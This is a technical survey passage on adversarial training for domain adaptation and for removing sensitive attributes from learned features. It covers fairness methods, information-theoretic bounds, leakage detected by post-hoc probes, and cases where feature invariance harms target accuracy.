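These accuracies are out of date, since researchers now usually start from much stronger pretrained networks. DANN is still a standard baseline for domain adaptation, but recent comparisons disagree about how good it is. In *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification* (2025), it gave the largest gain of any method on an updated Office collection, 9.4 per cent over a plain ResNet-50, ahead of several newer methods. The study reports the highest target accuracy, which a user could not identify without target labels. *On the Transferability and Discriminability of Representation Learning in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) ranks DANN much lower. It places DANN 25th on a test with twelve kinds of object, one place above the network without adaptation, and 13th on the larger DomainNet collection.

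Newer methods are not always more accurate. *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) still uses DANN as a baseline. When the networks started from random weights, DANN beat a later conditional version on all six Office transfers, but both did poorly. From Amazon to webcam, DANN reached 16.4 per cent accuracy and the conditional version 12.1 per cent. In its review of earlier work, *PAS* (2026) notes that older adaptation methods can outperform the latest ones when built on a modern pretrained network, that no method is best everywhere, and that adaptation sometimes lowers accuracy.

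Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026) report an example of such harm with text in *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?* They froze several language models, trained a small network on their features to tell favourable from unfavourable reviews, and tested it on film reviews and financial news. Neither DANN nor MMD helped any of the models on film reviews, which resemble the training reviews. On financial news, DANN raised the score of a small general model from 0.309 to 0.389, and DANN with MMD raised it to 0.637, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But DANN lowered the score of FinBERT, a model that had already had extra training on financial text, from 0.902 to 0.796, while MMD alone raised it to 0.923. The financial test had only 93 examples and these were single runs, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. Tran and colleagues suggest that the adversary eroded the features specific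 to financial language that had made FinBERT good at the task.

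## 2015 to 2018: from hiding the domain to hiding personal attributes

A DANN uses the domain only as a label for the adversary to predict, so any other known property of the inputs can replace it. If the label is each person's gender, the same updates train an encoder to hide gender. Domain adaptation hides the domain to improve accuracy on the target, so a DANN that classifies the target well is successful even if its features still reveal the domain. But when the goal is to hide gender, the encoder has failed if somebody can recover gender from its features, however accurate the task classifier is.

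### Censoring gender, race and printed names

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, made this substitution for decisions about people, taking the idea from Ganin and colleagues. Their adversary receives the features and predicts a binary attribute. The other networks minimise

Ltask + α · Lrec − λ · Ladv

Ltask and Ladv are the cross-entropy losses of the task classifier and the adversary, computed as in a DANN. Lrec is the squared error of a decoder that reconstructs the input from the features. The reconstruction term preserves information that a later task might need, so α can be 0 if the features will serve only one task. Training alternates between the adversary and the other networks.

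Edwards and Storkey measure discrimination as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. By the definition of the H-divergence, the discrimination of any classifier in H is at most half the H-divergence between the two groups' features. This bound does not include β, the term in the bound on target error that the user cannot check.

One experiment used the Adult dataset, which has census records of 45,222 Americans. The task was to hide gender while predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Another used about 100,000 hospital records, and the task was to hide whether a patient was Caucasian while predicting readmission. Edwards and Storkey compared the adversarial method with one from 2013 that describes each person by the probabilities of belonging to a few clusters. They scored both methods by accuracy minus t times discrimination, with t between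 0 and 3. For each t, they picked the best of 100 settings on validation data, and they repeated this on five random splits. The adversarial method scored higher at every t on both datasets, although on the hospital data its lead was statistically significant only up to about t = 2. On the census data, raising λ reduced discrimination up to a point, after which it made little difference.

They also removed text from photographs. They printed names on half of the roughly 10,000 face images in a training set. The adversary received the reconstructed image instead of the features and predicted whether it contained text. The network learned to paint over the names, even though it never saw the same photograph both with and without a name during training.

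### A physics classifier unaffected by pile-up

Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016), in *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*, trained a classifier against an adversary so that its output would not depend on a nuisance parameter, an uncertain experimental condition that affects the data but is of no interest in itself. Statisticians call a quantity a pivot if its distribution does not depend on such parameters. The adversary predicts the nuisance parameter from the classifier's output alone, which is a single score. If the parameter is continuous, the adversary outputs a probability density. The classifier is also trained on its own cross-entropy loss to preserve its accuracy. A review, *Dealing with Nuisance Parameters using Machine Learning in High Energy Physics* (2020), credits this work with the first use of adversarial networks against such uncertainties in high energy physics.

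In the main example, the classifier had to distinguish jets (narrow sprays of particles) produced by W bosons from the far more common ordinary jets at the Large Hadron Collider. The nuisance was pile-up, in which other proton collisions at the same moment add stray particles to the jets. The nuisance parameter had two values, one for no pile-up and one for an average of 50 extra collisions. Louppe and colleagues required the classifier's score to be independent of pile-up only for ordinary jets, because physicists use the score to test whether ordinary jets alone could explain the data.

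The measure of the classifier's performance was the approximate median significance, which is the power of the experiment's statistical test after allowing for the uncertainty about pile-up. It peaked at 7 without an adversary and at about 7.8 with λ = 10, so giving up some accuracy in classifying jets made the experiment as a whole more sensitive. With λ = 500 the peak fell because the classifier lost too much accuracy.

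### Hiding an attribute while supplying it elsewhere

Two methods from 2017 keep the features from revealing an attribute but supply that attribute to another part of the network. In *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2017), the encoder receives the attribute along with the input. Given the lighting of a photograph, for example, the encoder can learn to brighten dark pictures. Similarly, "gift" means poison in German, so a translation system needs the source language to compute the right features, even if those features should not reveal the language. An adversary learns to predict the attribute from the features, and gradient reversal trains the encoder to make that prediction harder. The task classifier's cross-entropy loss trains the encoder to keep the information the task needs.

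Xie and colleagues tested this on photographs of 38 people under five lighting conditions, with 190 images for training. A classifier identified the lighting with 96 per cent accuracy from the original images and 57 per cent from the learned features. Accuracy in recognising the person rose from 78 to 89 per cent. An earlier method based on MMD had hidden the lighting equally well, but its accuracy in recognising the person was only 85 per cent. Random guessing among five equally common conditions would be right 20 per cent of the time, so the learned features probably still contained a good deal of information about the lighting.

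For translation, each source language had its own encoder. Adding the adversary raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 35.3 to 36.1 for French into English and from 27.6 to 28.1 for German into English. The adversary had to be a recurrent network, which processes a sentence's features in sequence, because feed-forward adversaries did not work.

In *Fader Networks*, Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues (2017) instead supply the attribute to a decoder, so that users can change it in photographs of faces, for example by adding glasses. An encoder compresses the image into features, and the decoder reconstructs the image from the features and a list of attributes. If the networks are trained only to minimize squared reconstruction error, the decoder learns to ignore the list, because the features already show whether the person wears glasses. Lample and colleagues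 therefore add an adversary that predicts the attributes from the features, and they train the encoder to make it predict the opposite values. Once the features no longer reveal the glasses, the decoder can reconstruct the image only by using the list, and a user can then edit the photograph by changing the list.

The squared error preserves everything else about the face, and λ must be very small. Lample and colleagues raised λ from 0 to only 0.0001 over the first 500,000 training steps and found this gradual increase critical. They then asked people to judge images in which the network had changed one attribute, and compared the network with an earlier method, IcGAN.

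| Changed attribute | Change visible, IcGAN | Change visible, Fader Network | Fader image judged a real photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth open or closed | 10.1% | 66.2% | 79.0% |
| Smile | 9.9% | 97.1% | 31.4% |
| Glasses | 47.5% | 76.6% | 45.3% |

The decoder clearly uses the list, as intended. This is weaker evidence that the original attribute is gone from the features, since a decoder can follow the list even if some trace of the attribute remains in them.

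### What the best adversary's loss measures

Most of these methods train against an adversary's cross-entropy, and this quantity has an exact meaning in information theory. Let h now stand for the features, z for the attribute, and H for entropy, which measures uncertainty. For a binary attribute whose two values are equally common, H(z) = log 2 = 0.693 nats, the nat being the unit of information when logarithms are natural. H(z|h) is the average uncertainty about the attribute that remains once the features are known. The mutual information is the difference between the two:

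I(z; h) = H(z) − H(z|h)

It is 0 exactly when the features are invariant.

Let p(z|h) be the true probability of the attribute given the features, and q(z|h) the probability that the adversary outputs. The adversary's loss on one example splits into two parts:

−log q(z|h) = −log p(z|h) + log [p(z|h) / q(z|h)]

Averaged over all examples, the first part is H(z|h). The average of the second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q, which is never negative and is 0 only if q equals p. Therefore

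adversary's loss = H(z|h) + KL(p ‖ q)

The best possible adversary outputs the true probabilities of the attribute z given the features h, and its loss is H(z|h). The mutual information between the features and the attribute is H(z) − H(z|h). Since H(z) depends only on the data, an encoder that maximises the best adversary's loss minimises this mutual information.

The same argument applies to the task classifier, whose lowest possible loss is H(y|h) for a task label y. Xie and colleagues conclude that the encoder minimises

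H(y|h) − λ · H(z|h)

Both terms can reach their best values together if the attribute is unrelated to the task, as lighting is to a person's identity. When the attribute and the task are related, as gender and income are in the census data, the terms trade off against each other and λ sets the balance.

The best adversary's loss can never exceed H(z), because an adversary can always ignore the features and output the overall frequencies.

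### Why a high loss proves little

Because the Kullback–Leibler divergence cannot be negative, the loss of any adversary is at least H(z|h). Substituting this into the definition of mutual information gives

I(z; h) ≥ H(z) − adversary's loss

The loss here is an average over the whole distribution. An adversary can memorise its training set, so the loss should be estimated on examples the adversary was not trained on.

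Suppose that the features of a review contain a single yes-or-no number that points to the right shop 80 per cent of the time, and that the two shops are equally common. The mutual information is 0.193 nats. Three adversaries could read the same number and put different degrees of trust in it:

| Probability given to the indicated shop | Adversary's loss | Leakage it proves | True leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
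| 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| 0.95 | 0.640 | 0.053 | 0.193 |
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.193 |

If any adversary reaches a loss of 0.50 nats, the leakage is at least 0.19 nats. An adversary with a loss of 0.69 has failed to find any leakage, but another classifier might still succeed.

The gap can be as large as the whole entropy of the attribute. For example, the shop might be the XOR of two random yes-or-no features, the kind of relation that Schmidhuber's linear predictors missed. The features then determine the shop completely, but a linear adversary cannot get its loss below 0.693. An encoder can therefore raise the adversary's loss either by removing information or by rearranging it into a form the adversary cannot use, and the loss is the same in both cases.

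Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, describe a fundamental problem with adversarial training, which is that it minimises a lower bound on leakage. Guaranteeing that leakage is small requires minimising an upper bound. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018) similarly notes that an adversarial estimate of the paper's own upper bound becomes valid only when the adversary approaches its global optimum. Adversarial training does minimise the information that classifiers of the adversary's own kind can use, a quantity described in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020).

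One response is to do without the adversary, as Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, proposed. Gupta and colleagues start from the identity

I(z; h) = I(h; x) − I(h; x|z)

where x is the input. It holds if the encoder computes the features from the input and independent noise. They estimate the first term from above and the second from below, so the difference is an upper bound on leakage. They also prove that a limit on I(z; h) limits the difference in favourable decisions for every classifier that uses only the features.

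### Demographic parity and equalised odds

Whether an encoder should completely hide an attribute depends on which kind of fairness the user wants. Demographic parity requires favourable decisions to be equally common in both groups. Equalised odds requires both groups to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.

A predictor can satisfy equalised odds and still be far from demographic parity. In the census test set used in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018), 11 per cent of the women and 30 per cent of the men earned more than $50,000. A perfect predictor of income would satisfy equalised odds because it would make no errors in either group. But it would select men and women at these different rates, violating demographic parity by 19 percentage points.

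An adversary that receives only the features enforces demographic parity. If even the best possible adversary can only guess the attribute, the features are independent of it, and so is every decision based only on them. This adversary would penalise even a perfect predictor of income, because income helps predict gender.

To aim for equalised odds, researchers also give the adversary the true task label. Its lowest possible loss is then H(z|h, y), which cannot exceed H(z|y), the uncertainty about gender that remains when income is known. The encoder reaches this maximum when the features reveal nothing more about gender among people with the same true income label. Any classifier using these features then has the same error rates for both genders. The features may still reveal gender through income, because the adversary already receives the income label and so this information does not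 lower its loss. Training the adversary only on examples with one value of the label gives equal opportunity, which equalises one of the two error rates. Louppe and colleagues imposed this kind of condition when they required independence from pile-up only for ordinary jets.

*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) turned this correspondence into a method called LAFTR. For demographic parity, the adversary maximises its rate of correct guesses in one group plus its rate in the other, minus 1. Suppose a classifier approves 70 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B. An adversary that guesses "A" for everyone approved and "B" for everyone else is right about 70 per cent of group A and 60 per cent of group B, so it scores 0.7 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.3, which equals the classifier's parity gap. The best possible adversary scores at least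 as much, so its score is an upper limit on the gap of every classifier using the features, but a weaker adversary's score may be lower than some classifier's gap.

Madras and colleagues preferred this score to cross-entropy because it weights both groups equally. In their example, 95 per cent of people belong to one group, and a single yes-or-no feature separates the groups only weakly. An adversary with the lowest possible cross-entropy never gives the minority a probability above 0.4, so with a threshold of 0.5 it assigns everyone to the majority and detects no gap. Guessing directly from the feature would reveal a gap of 0.37. The adversary misses the gap partly because of the threshold. Its cross-entropy is 0.167 nats, compared with 0.199 nats if it ignored the feature, so the loss does reflect the leakage.

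### Adversaries on features and on outputs

Zhang and colleagues, like Louppe and colleagues, gave their adversary the classifier's output instead of its features. In their census experiment it also received the true income label, in order to enforce equalised odds. Their update for the classifier's weights follows the direction

g − projection of g onto a − λ · a

where g is the gradient of the task loss and a is the gradient of the adversary's loss. The last term is the usual reversed gradient. The projection removes any part of the task gradient that points along a. With g = (2, 1), a = (1, 0) and λ = 1, reversal alone gives (1, 1), and descending in that direction still lowers the adversary's loss. With the projection, the direction is (−1, 1), and descending it raises the adversary's loss.

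Accuracy fell from 86.0 to 84.5 per cent, and the error rates became nearly equal:

| Error rate | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negatives | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

Almost all of the reduction in the false-negative gap came from the classifier missing more of the high-earning men. It identified only two more of the 590 high-earning women. Equalised odds requires only that the two groups' error rates match, so a classifier can meet it by improving for one group or by getting worse for the other.

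An output adversary has a simpler task than a feature adversary, and its result is easier to check because anyone with the labels can count the errors in each group. But it protects only that one output. Removing information about an attribute from the features protects every output computed from them, since no calculation on the features can add that information back. A classifier trained with an output adversary can make fair predictions from features that another classifier could easily use to recover gender.

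This matters when one organisation produces the features and others build classifiers on them, which is the situation Madras and colleagues had in mind. They tested it on insurance records of more than 60,000 patients, hiding whether a patient was over 70. They trained the encoder so that a decoder could reconstruct the record from its features, with squared error as the loss. Without this term, the adversary would have removed everything unrelated to the original task. They then froze the encoder and trained ordinary classifiers on its features to predict ten medical conditions that had not been used to train it. The unfairness below is the difference in false positive rates between the two age groups plus the difference in false negative rates, averaged over the results reported for each of the ten conditions.

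| Encoder trained with | Average unfairness | Probe's accuracy on age |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 0.24 | 78.7% |
| Adversary on outputs | 0.25 | 78.7% |
| Adversary on features | 0.16 | 76.1% |

The output adversary did not help on the new tasks. For seven of the ten conditions, the feature adversary gave fairer predictions than the encoders above, an encoder trained with a fairness penalty on its outputs, and a classifier trained directly on the records. Always guessing the larger age group would be right about 74 per cent of the time. Measured as accuracy above that baseline, the feature adversary cut the leakage of age from about 5 percentage points to 2.

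A more recent method uses one adversary to train the encoder and another to evaluate it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, let the user choose a limit on the parity gap and an acceptable probability of exceeding it. Once the encoder is fixed, they train the second adversary and measure its success on held-out data. They release the encoder only if a statistical upper bound on the gap is within the user's limit. With the acceptable probability set at 10 per cent, their encoders stayed within the limit in at least 90 per cent of runs. LAFTR often exceeded the limit on test data, even though it could meet it on validation data. The statistical test accounts for chance variation in the held-out data, but the guarantee also assumes that the second adversary is the best possible one, which training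 can only approximate.

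## 2018 to 2022: information that survives a defeated adversary

An adversary's loss gives only a lower bound on leakage, so in theory a lot of information could remain after the adversary has failed. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, measured how much remains in practice. They trained networks on tweets until the adversary's accuracy fell to chance, froze the encoder, and trained a new probe with the adversary's architecture on the same tweets. The probe did better than chance in every setting they tried.

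### Hiding race, gender and age in tweets

Elazar and Goldberg trained each network on one of two tasks. The sentiment task was to classify tweets as positive or negative, with labels based on emojis that they then deleted from the tweets. The mention task was to detect whether a tweet had mentioned another user, after they had deleted the user names. Neither task has an obvious connection with the attributes they wanted to hide, which were race, gender and age (18 to 34, or 35 and over).

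The gender and age labels came from tweets by 436 people whose details annotators had looked up on LinkedIn. The race labels came from a much larger corpus, in which a statistical model had inferred each author's race from location and wording. Because these labels depend partly on the words, race is unusually easy to predict from the tweets. Networks trained directly to predict each attribute were right 83.9 per cent of the time for race, 67.7 per cent for gender and 64.8 per cent for age.

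The encoder was a one-layer LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a tweet word by word and outputs a vector of 300 numbers. The task classifier and the adversary each had one hidden layer of 300 units, and a gradient reversal layer with λ = 1 connected the adversary to the encoder. Elazar and Goldberg trained each network on about 160,000 tweets and evaluated it on 10,000. They balanced both sets so that guessing was right half the time and a tweet's sentiment could not be used to predict its author's race.

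An encoder trained on balanced data does not need to represent race to predict sentiment. Yet when encoders were trained without an adversary, a probe recovered race with 64.5 per cent accuracy from the sentiment features and 71.5 per cent from the mention features. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, found the same tendency in several image and text models and concluded that censoring cannot prevent it for some tasks.

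Adversarial training lowered the probe's accuracy in all four settings:

| Task and hidden attribute | Probe, no adversary | Probe, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

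In the first setting, the adversary's accuracy had fallen to 49.0 per cent, so anyone watching the training would have concluded that the information about race was gone. But the probe reached 56.0 per cent, seven points higher, and with 10,000 tweets the standard error of each figure is only about half a point. (Elazar and Goldberg give the gap as 5.0 points, apparently because reversing the adversary's answers would raise its accuracy to 51 per cent.) Adversarial training removed more than half of the measured leakage in this setting, but less than two points out of ten for gender.

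Adversarial training left some of the unwanted information even in the tweets used for training, so the problem was not just a failure to generalize to new tweets. Elazar and Goldberg trained probes on 90 per cent of the training tweets and tested them on the remaining 10 per cent, where the probes reached between 58.1 and 64.3 per cent accuracy. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, a probe recovered race from the sentiment features with 59.7 per cent accuracy, higher than the original 56.0 per cent.

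### Larger, heavier and multiple adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg then strengthened the adversary in three ways. They gave it up to 8,000 hidden units, raised λ, or trained several adversaries at once from different random starting weights. The probe kept its 300 hidden units throughout. These are some of its accuracies:

| Adversary used in training | Race (sentiment) | Gender (mention) | Age (mention) |
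|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 60.1% | 59.4% |
| One, 300 units, λ = 1 | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| One, 5,000 units | 56.2% | 55.6% | 60.2% |
| One, 8,000 units | 57.1% | 55.4% | 59.8% |
| One, 300 units, λ = 1.5 | 57.4% | 54.9% | 56.8% |
| Five, 300 units each | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

A larger adversary helped hide gender but not race, and the two largest left age slightly easier to recover than no adversary did. Five adversaries did better than one in all three columns. However, with five, the sentiment classifier stayed at chance for the first five passes through the data, and with ten it never learned the task. Setting λ to 5 had the same effect on sentiment. Elazar and Goldberg also tried adding layers to the adversary, restarting it at intervals, and training it for a while before its gradient reached the encoder. None of these improved on the methods in the table.

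### Why a new probe succeeds

In the basic experiment, the probe succeeded because the encoder had stopped changing. The probe had the same architecture as the adversary, so greater capacity does not explain its success.

In the one-number network used earlier to explain gradient reversal, suppose the encoder weight w starts at 0.5 and the adversary weight v starts at 2. With very small steps, the weights follow a circle that passes through w = −2.06 and v = 0, where the adversary's loss equals the loss from guessing. Yet the target input's feature is then −2.06 and the source input's is 2.06, which is the furthest apart they ever get. If we freeze the encoder at that moment and train a probe from v = 0, a single step of size 0.1 moves v to −0.21, and the probe classifies both inputs correctly.

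Moyer and colleagues saw this with real data when they re-ran the method of Xie and colleagues. The adversary trained with the encoder predicted the attribute badly, but a new one trained afterwards predicted it easily. They attribute the failure to adversaries that are far from optimal and so give the encoder poor gradients, and they suggest training the adversary for longer between encoder updates.

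Another remedy is to choose an adversary simple enough to solve exactly. *Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers* (2021) uses ridge regression, a form of linear regression with a penalty on large weights, either directly or with a kernel. A formula gives the adversary's best weights for any encoder, so the adversary never lags behind and the circling stops. However, such formulas exist only for simple adversaries, and a more complex probe may still find information they miss.

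Lag probably doesn't fully explain the leakage from the tweets. Elazar and Goldberg trained ten networks with different random seeds and looked for tweets whose race label the probes almost always got right. These tweets contained rarer words than tweets on which the probes disagreed. A rare word strongly associated with one group occurs in few training batches, so the adversary's gradient seldom changes its word vector. But when Elazar and Goldberg combined the word vectors of one encoder with the LSTM of another, most of the leakage came from the LSTM, so rare words account for only part of it.

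A probe can also succeed because it belongs to a different family from the adversary. Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, tested three adversarial methods on census data, first with classifiers of the kind used in training and then with others:

| Method | Same kind as the adversary | Different kind |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 50.0% | 85.2% |
| LAFTR | 72.1% | 84.6% |
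| Adversarial forgetting | 66.7% | 74.5% |

For LAFTR, the different classifier was larger, with three hidden layers of 200 units instead of one layer of 8. For the other two methods, simple preprocessing of the features, proposed by Gupta and colleagues, was enough to recover the information. The maximum-entropy method trains the encoder to make its adversary's predictions as uncertain as possible, and it fully succeeded against that kind of adversary. *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (2019), which introduced the method, describes the adversary used in training as a proxy for an unknown one that arrives once the encoder is fixed. In this case, the proxy's results gave no indication that the information could still be recovered.

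### Removing the attribute without an adversary

Moyer and colleagues concluded that adversarial training was unnecessary for this purpose. Their alternative minimises an upper bound on the mutual information between the features h and the attribute z:

I(z; h) ≤ C + R − H(x|z)

The encoder adds random noise to its features, so each input x produces a distribution of features instead of a single vector. C is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between that distribution and the distribution of features over all inputs. C is large when the features contain a lot of information about the input. R is the loss of a decoder that reconstructs the input from the features and the attribute. H(x|z) depends only on the data.

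Suppose the attribute is gender. Any information about gender in the features raises C but does not lower R, because the decoder already receives gender separately. The encoder therefore does best by leaving gender out and using its limited capacity for the rest of the record. Fader Networks also give the decoder the attribute, but use an adversary instead of C.

Moyer and colleagues tested this on the Adult census data, where always guessing the more common gender is right 67.5 per cent of the time. A probe trained afterwards recovered gender with 88.8 per cent accuracy from features learned by the adversarial method of Xie and colleagues, and with 77.6 per cent accuracy from those learned by Moyer and colleagues' method. Accuracy on the income task was 83.1 per cent with Xie and colleagues' method and 84.2 per cent with Moyer and colleagues'. Four probes, with zero to three hidden layers,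 were all least accurate at recovering gender from Moyer and colleagues' features.

The comparison may slightly overstate the new method's advantage. Moyer and colleagues could not reproduce the much lower leakage that Xie and colleagues had reported, and they acknowledge that they may have accidentally built a stronger probe. In an earlier version of their paper, a baseline had also failed to converge. Their own features still leaked ten percentage points. Minimising the bound does not show how much leakage remains, because H(x|z) is unknown for real data. Their method therefore needs testing with probes as much as an adversarial one does.

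### Does the leakage carry over to new data?

A year later, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, re-examined the Twitter experiments in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019). They distinguish three kinds of correlation that a probe might use. A phrase like "as a mother" indicates gender in most contexts. The word "bling" might indicate one age group in reviews of accessories and another in film reviews. Other correlations arise by chance in a finite sample and don't hold outside it. A probe that scores above chance on held-out tweets from the same collection could be using any of the three.

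Barrett and colleagues repeated the mention task with gender and age. They trained probes on the original collection and applied them to other data. The figures below are for gender.

| Data used to score the probe | Encoder without adversary | Encoder with adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Original collection, new authors | 56.8% | 53.7% |
| New Twitter sample, 100 authors | 50.9% | 52.6% |
| Another Twitter sample | 51.6% | 50.7% |
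| Blogs | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Hotel reviews | 50.4% | 49.3% |

The age results were similar, except that the probe reached 55.1 per cent on blogs with the adversarially trained encoder. Surprisingly, even the encoder trained without an adversary (first column) barely revealed gender outside the original collection, which suggests that there was little general information about gender to remove. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the leakage would not have biased the network's decisions on new samples.

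This seriously weakens the gender and age results as evidence of bias, but the main finding still holds. On the tweets where both classifiers were scored, the adversary performed at chance but the probe did better, so the adversary's score was misleading for those tweets. Barrett and colleagues themselves call their results "orthogonal" to the claim that adversarial training does not always remove bias.

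They also did not test race, which had leaked the most. The probe scored 59.7 per cent on 166,000 unseen tweets, which shows that the race leakage did not just come from one small sample. But those tweets came from the same corpus and had the same automatic labels, so the result does not show that the leakage would persist on another platform. I expect dialect to carry over better than the quirks of 436 people, but neither paper tested this.

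The reply also leaves open why a probe trained on tweets can fail on hotel reviews. The reviews' features may hide gender, or they may encode it differently from the tweets' features. Telling these apart would require training a new probe on hotel reviews, which someone with labelled reviews could do, but Barrett and colleagues trained theirs only on tweets.

### When the attribute is correlated with the task

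Elazar and Goldberg mostly used balanced data, where the task label doesn't predict the attribute. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, studied the case where the two are correlated. Their main theoretical result is that a probe for gender may rely partly on features that don't represent gender, even if the gender features alone would give perfect accuracy.

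A small example shows why. Suppose that each person has a gender feature g, positive for women and negative for men, and a profession feature p, which is 1 for accountants and −1 for pharmacists. There are four people:

| Person | g | p | g + p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, accountant | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Woman, pharmacist | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Man, pharmacist | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Man, accountant | −3 | 1 | −2 |

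The sign of g identifies every person's gender. But linear classifiers trained for long enough tend towards the boundary with the largest margin, which is the distance to the nearest example. The margin is 1 if the probe uses g alone and 1.41 if it uses g + p, so the probe gives profession as much weight as gender. Profession is uncorrelated with gender across the four people, but a correlation among the two who are hardest to classify by g is enough to produce this result.

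Now suppose we try to remove gender from the features by deleting the direction this probe uses. This is one round of null-space projection, a method for removing information from features after training. The profession feature becomes (p − g)/2, which is 0 for the female accountant and 2 for the male one. A profession classifier that had ignored gender now depends on it. A second round deletes the only remaining direction, so the features no longer contain any information.

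Kumar and colleagues prove a related result for adversarial training in which the trainable part of the encoder is a linear layer. Under their assumptions, there is always an encoder that keeps some of the attribute but gives the adversary the same accuracy as a clean encoder, which keeps none of it, and has a larger margin on the task. Under a further assumption about the hardest examples, this encoder also has a lower combined loss, so minimizing that loss would not produce the clean encoder.

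The assumptions are restrictive, but experiments with RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, showed the same failures without them. In one task, the network had to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the attribute to remove was the presence of negation words such as "never". Kumar and colleagues applied repeated null-space projection to classifiers that did not use negation, which reduced them to guessing whenever negation was correlated with contradiction in the data. Adversarial training reduced ordinary classifiers' reliance on negation but left a substantial amount, and it made a classifier that had not used negation start to use it. On two sets of tweets, where the attributes were gender and race, adversarial training did not significantly reduce reliance on them.

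To measure reliance, they look only at the examples where the usual correlation breaks, such as contradictions without a negation word. If f is a classifier's accuracy on these examples and c is the accuracy of a clean classifier, the spuriousness score is

|1 − f/c|

A clean classifier is trained on examples that all have the same value of the attribute, so it cannot learn the correlation. If the clean classifier gets 80 per cent of examples right and another classifier gets 60 per cent, the second classifier has a score of 0.25.

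This score measures whether a classifier uses an attribute, while a probe measures whether the attribute can be read from the features. Kumar and colleagues object that Elazar and Goldberg counted any readable attribute as a failure, although a classifier may ignore information that its features contain. The objection is fair for a single finished classifier, and the spuriousness score is the better test in that case. But probes are still necessary if other people will build their own classifiers on the features.

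### Testing an encoder after training

Elazar and Goldberg's practical advice was that the adversary's score "cannot be trusted" and that someone must check the features with a separately trained classifier. Together with the later work, this leads to a test in four steps:

1. Freeze the encoder and set aside labelled examples that neither it nor the adversary has seen. Use some to train the probes and the rest to score them, with no author in both parts. Balance the attribute against the task label. Otherwise, if the two agree for 80 per cent of the examples, a probe can reach 80 per cent accuracy just by predicting the task.
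2. Train several new probes until they stop improving. One should have the adversary's architecture, and the others should include a linear classifier, decision trees and a network larger than the adversary.
3. Report the best probe's accuracy alongside chance, the adversary's final accuracy, and a probe's accuracy on the same network trained without an adversary. If the probe with the adversary's architecture beats the adversary, the adversary had not caught up with the encoder. If only the other probes succeed, the information is in a form that the adversary could not use.
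4. Repeat the scoring on data from another source, and also train new probes there. If the old probes fail and the new ones succeed, the attribute is still in the features but in a different form.

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, followed much of this procedure. They trained a logistic regression, boosted decision trees and three neural networks as probes on held-out features, and reported the highest score. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance. On chest X-rays, the best score was 0.98 before removal. After removal by normalizing flows, which do not use an adversary, it was 0.62 in one diagnostic task and 0.64 in another. On five tabular datasets, the best scores after the same kind of removal were between 0.52 and 0.58. No method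 in the study made the features exactly invariant.

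## 2019 to 2026: when making features match does harm

An encoder that removes every trace of the domain can ruin the task classifier in the process. Adversarial training makes target features look like source features, but it doesn't ensure that a favourable review ends up among other favourable reviews. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) constructed an extreme case in which the features of the two domains match exactly and the classifier is perfect on the source but wrong on every target input.

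### A perfect match with every target label wrong

Each input in the example is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ are positive. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ are positive. A classifier that outputs "positive" between −½ and 1½ makes no errors in either domain.

Now let an encoder add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both sets of features are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no adversary or probe can do better than guessing. But the classes have changed places:

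| Feature | Source input | Target input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.75, negative | 1.25, positive |
| 0.75 | −0.25, positive | 1.75, negative |

The two domains have opposite labels at every feature value, so whatever a classifier predicts for a given value is right in one domain and wrong in the other. Its two error rates therefore always add up to 1, and lowering the source error raises the target error by the same amount.

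This doesn't contradict the bound on target error, because that bound includes β, the lowest sum of source and target errors that any one classifier can achieve. The encoder raised β from 0 for the raw inputs to 1 for the features. Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound that replaces β with the average disagreement between the two domains' true labelling rules. This bound makes the cause of the failure easier to see, but the disagreement is as hard to measure as β.

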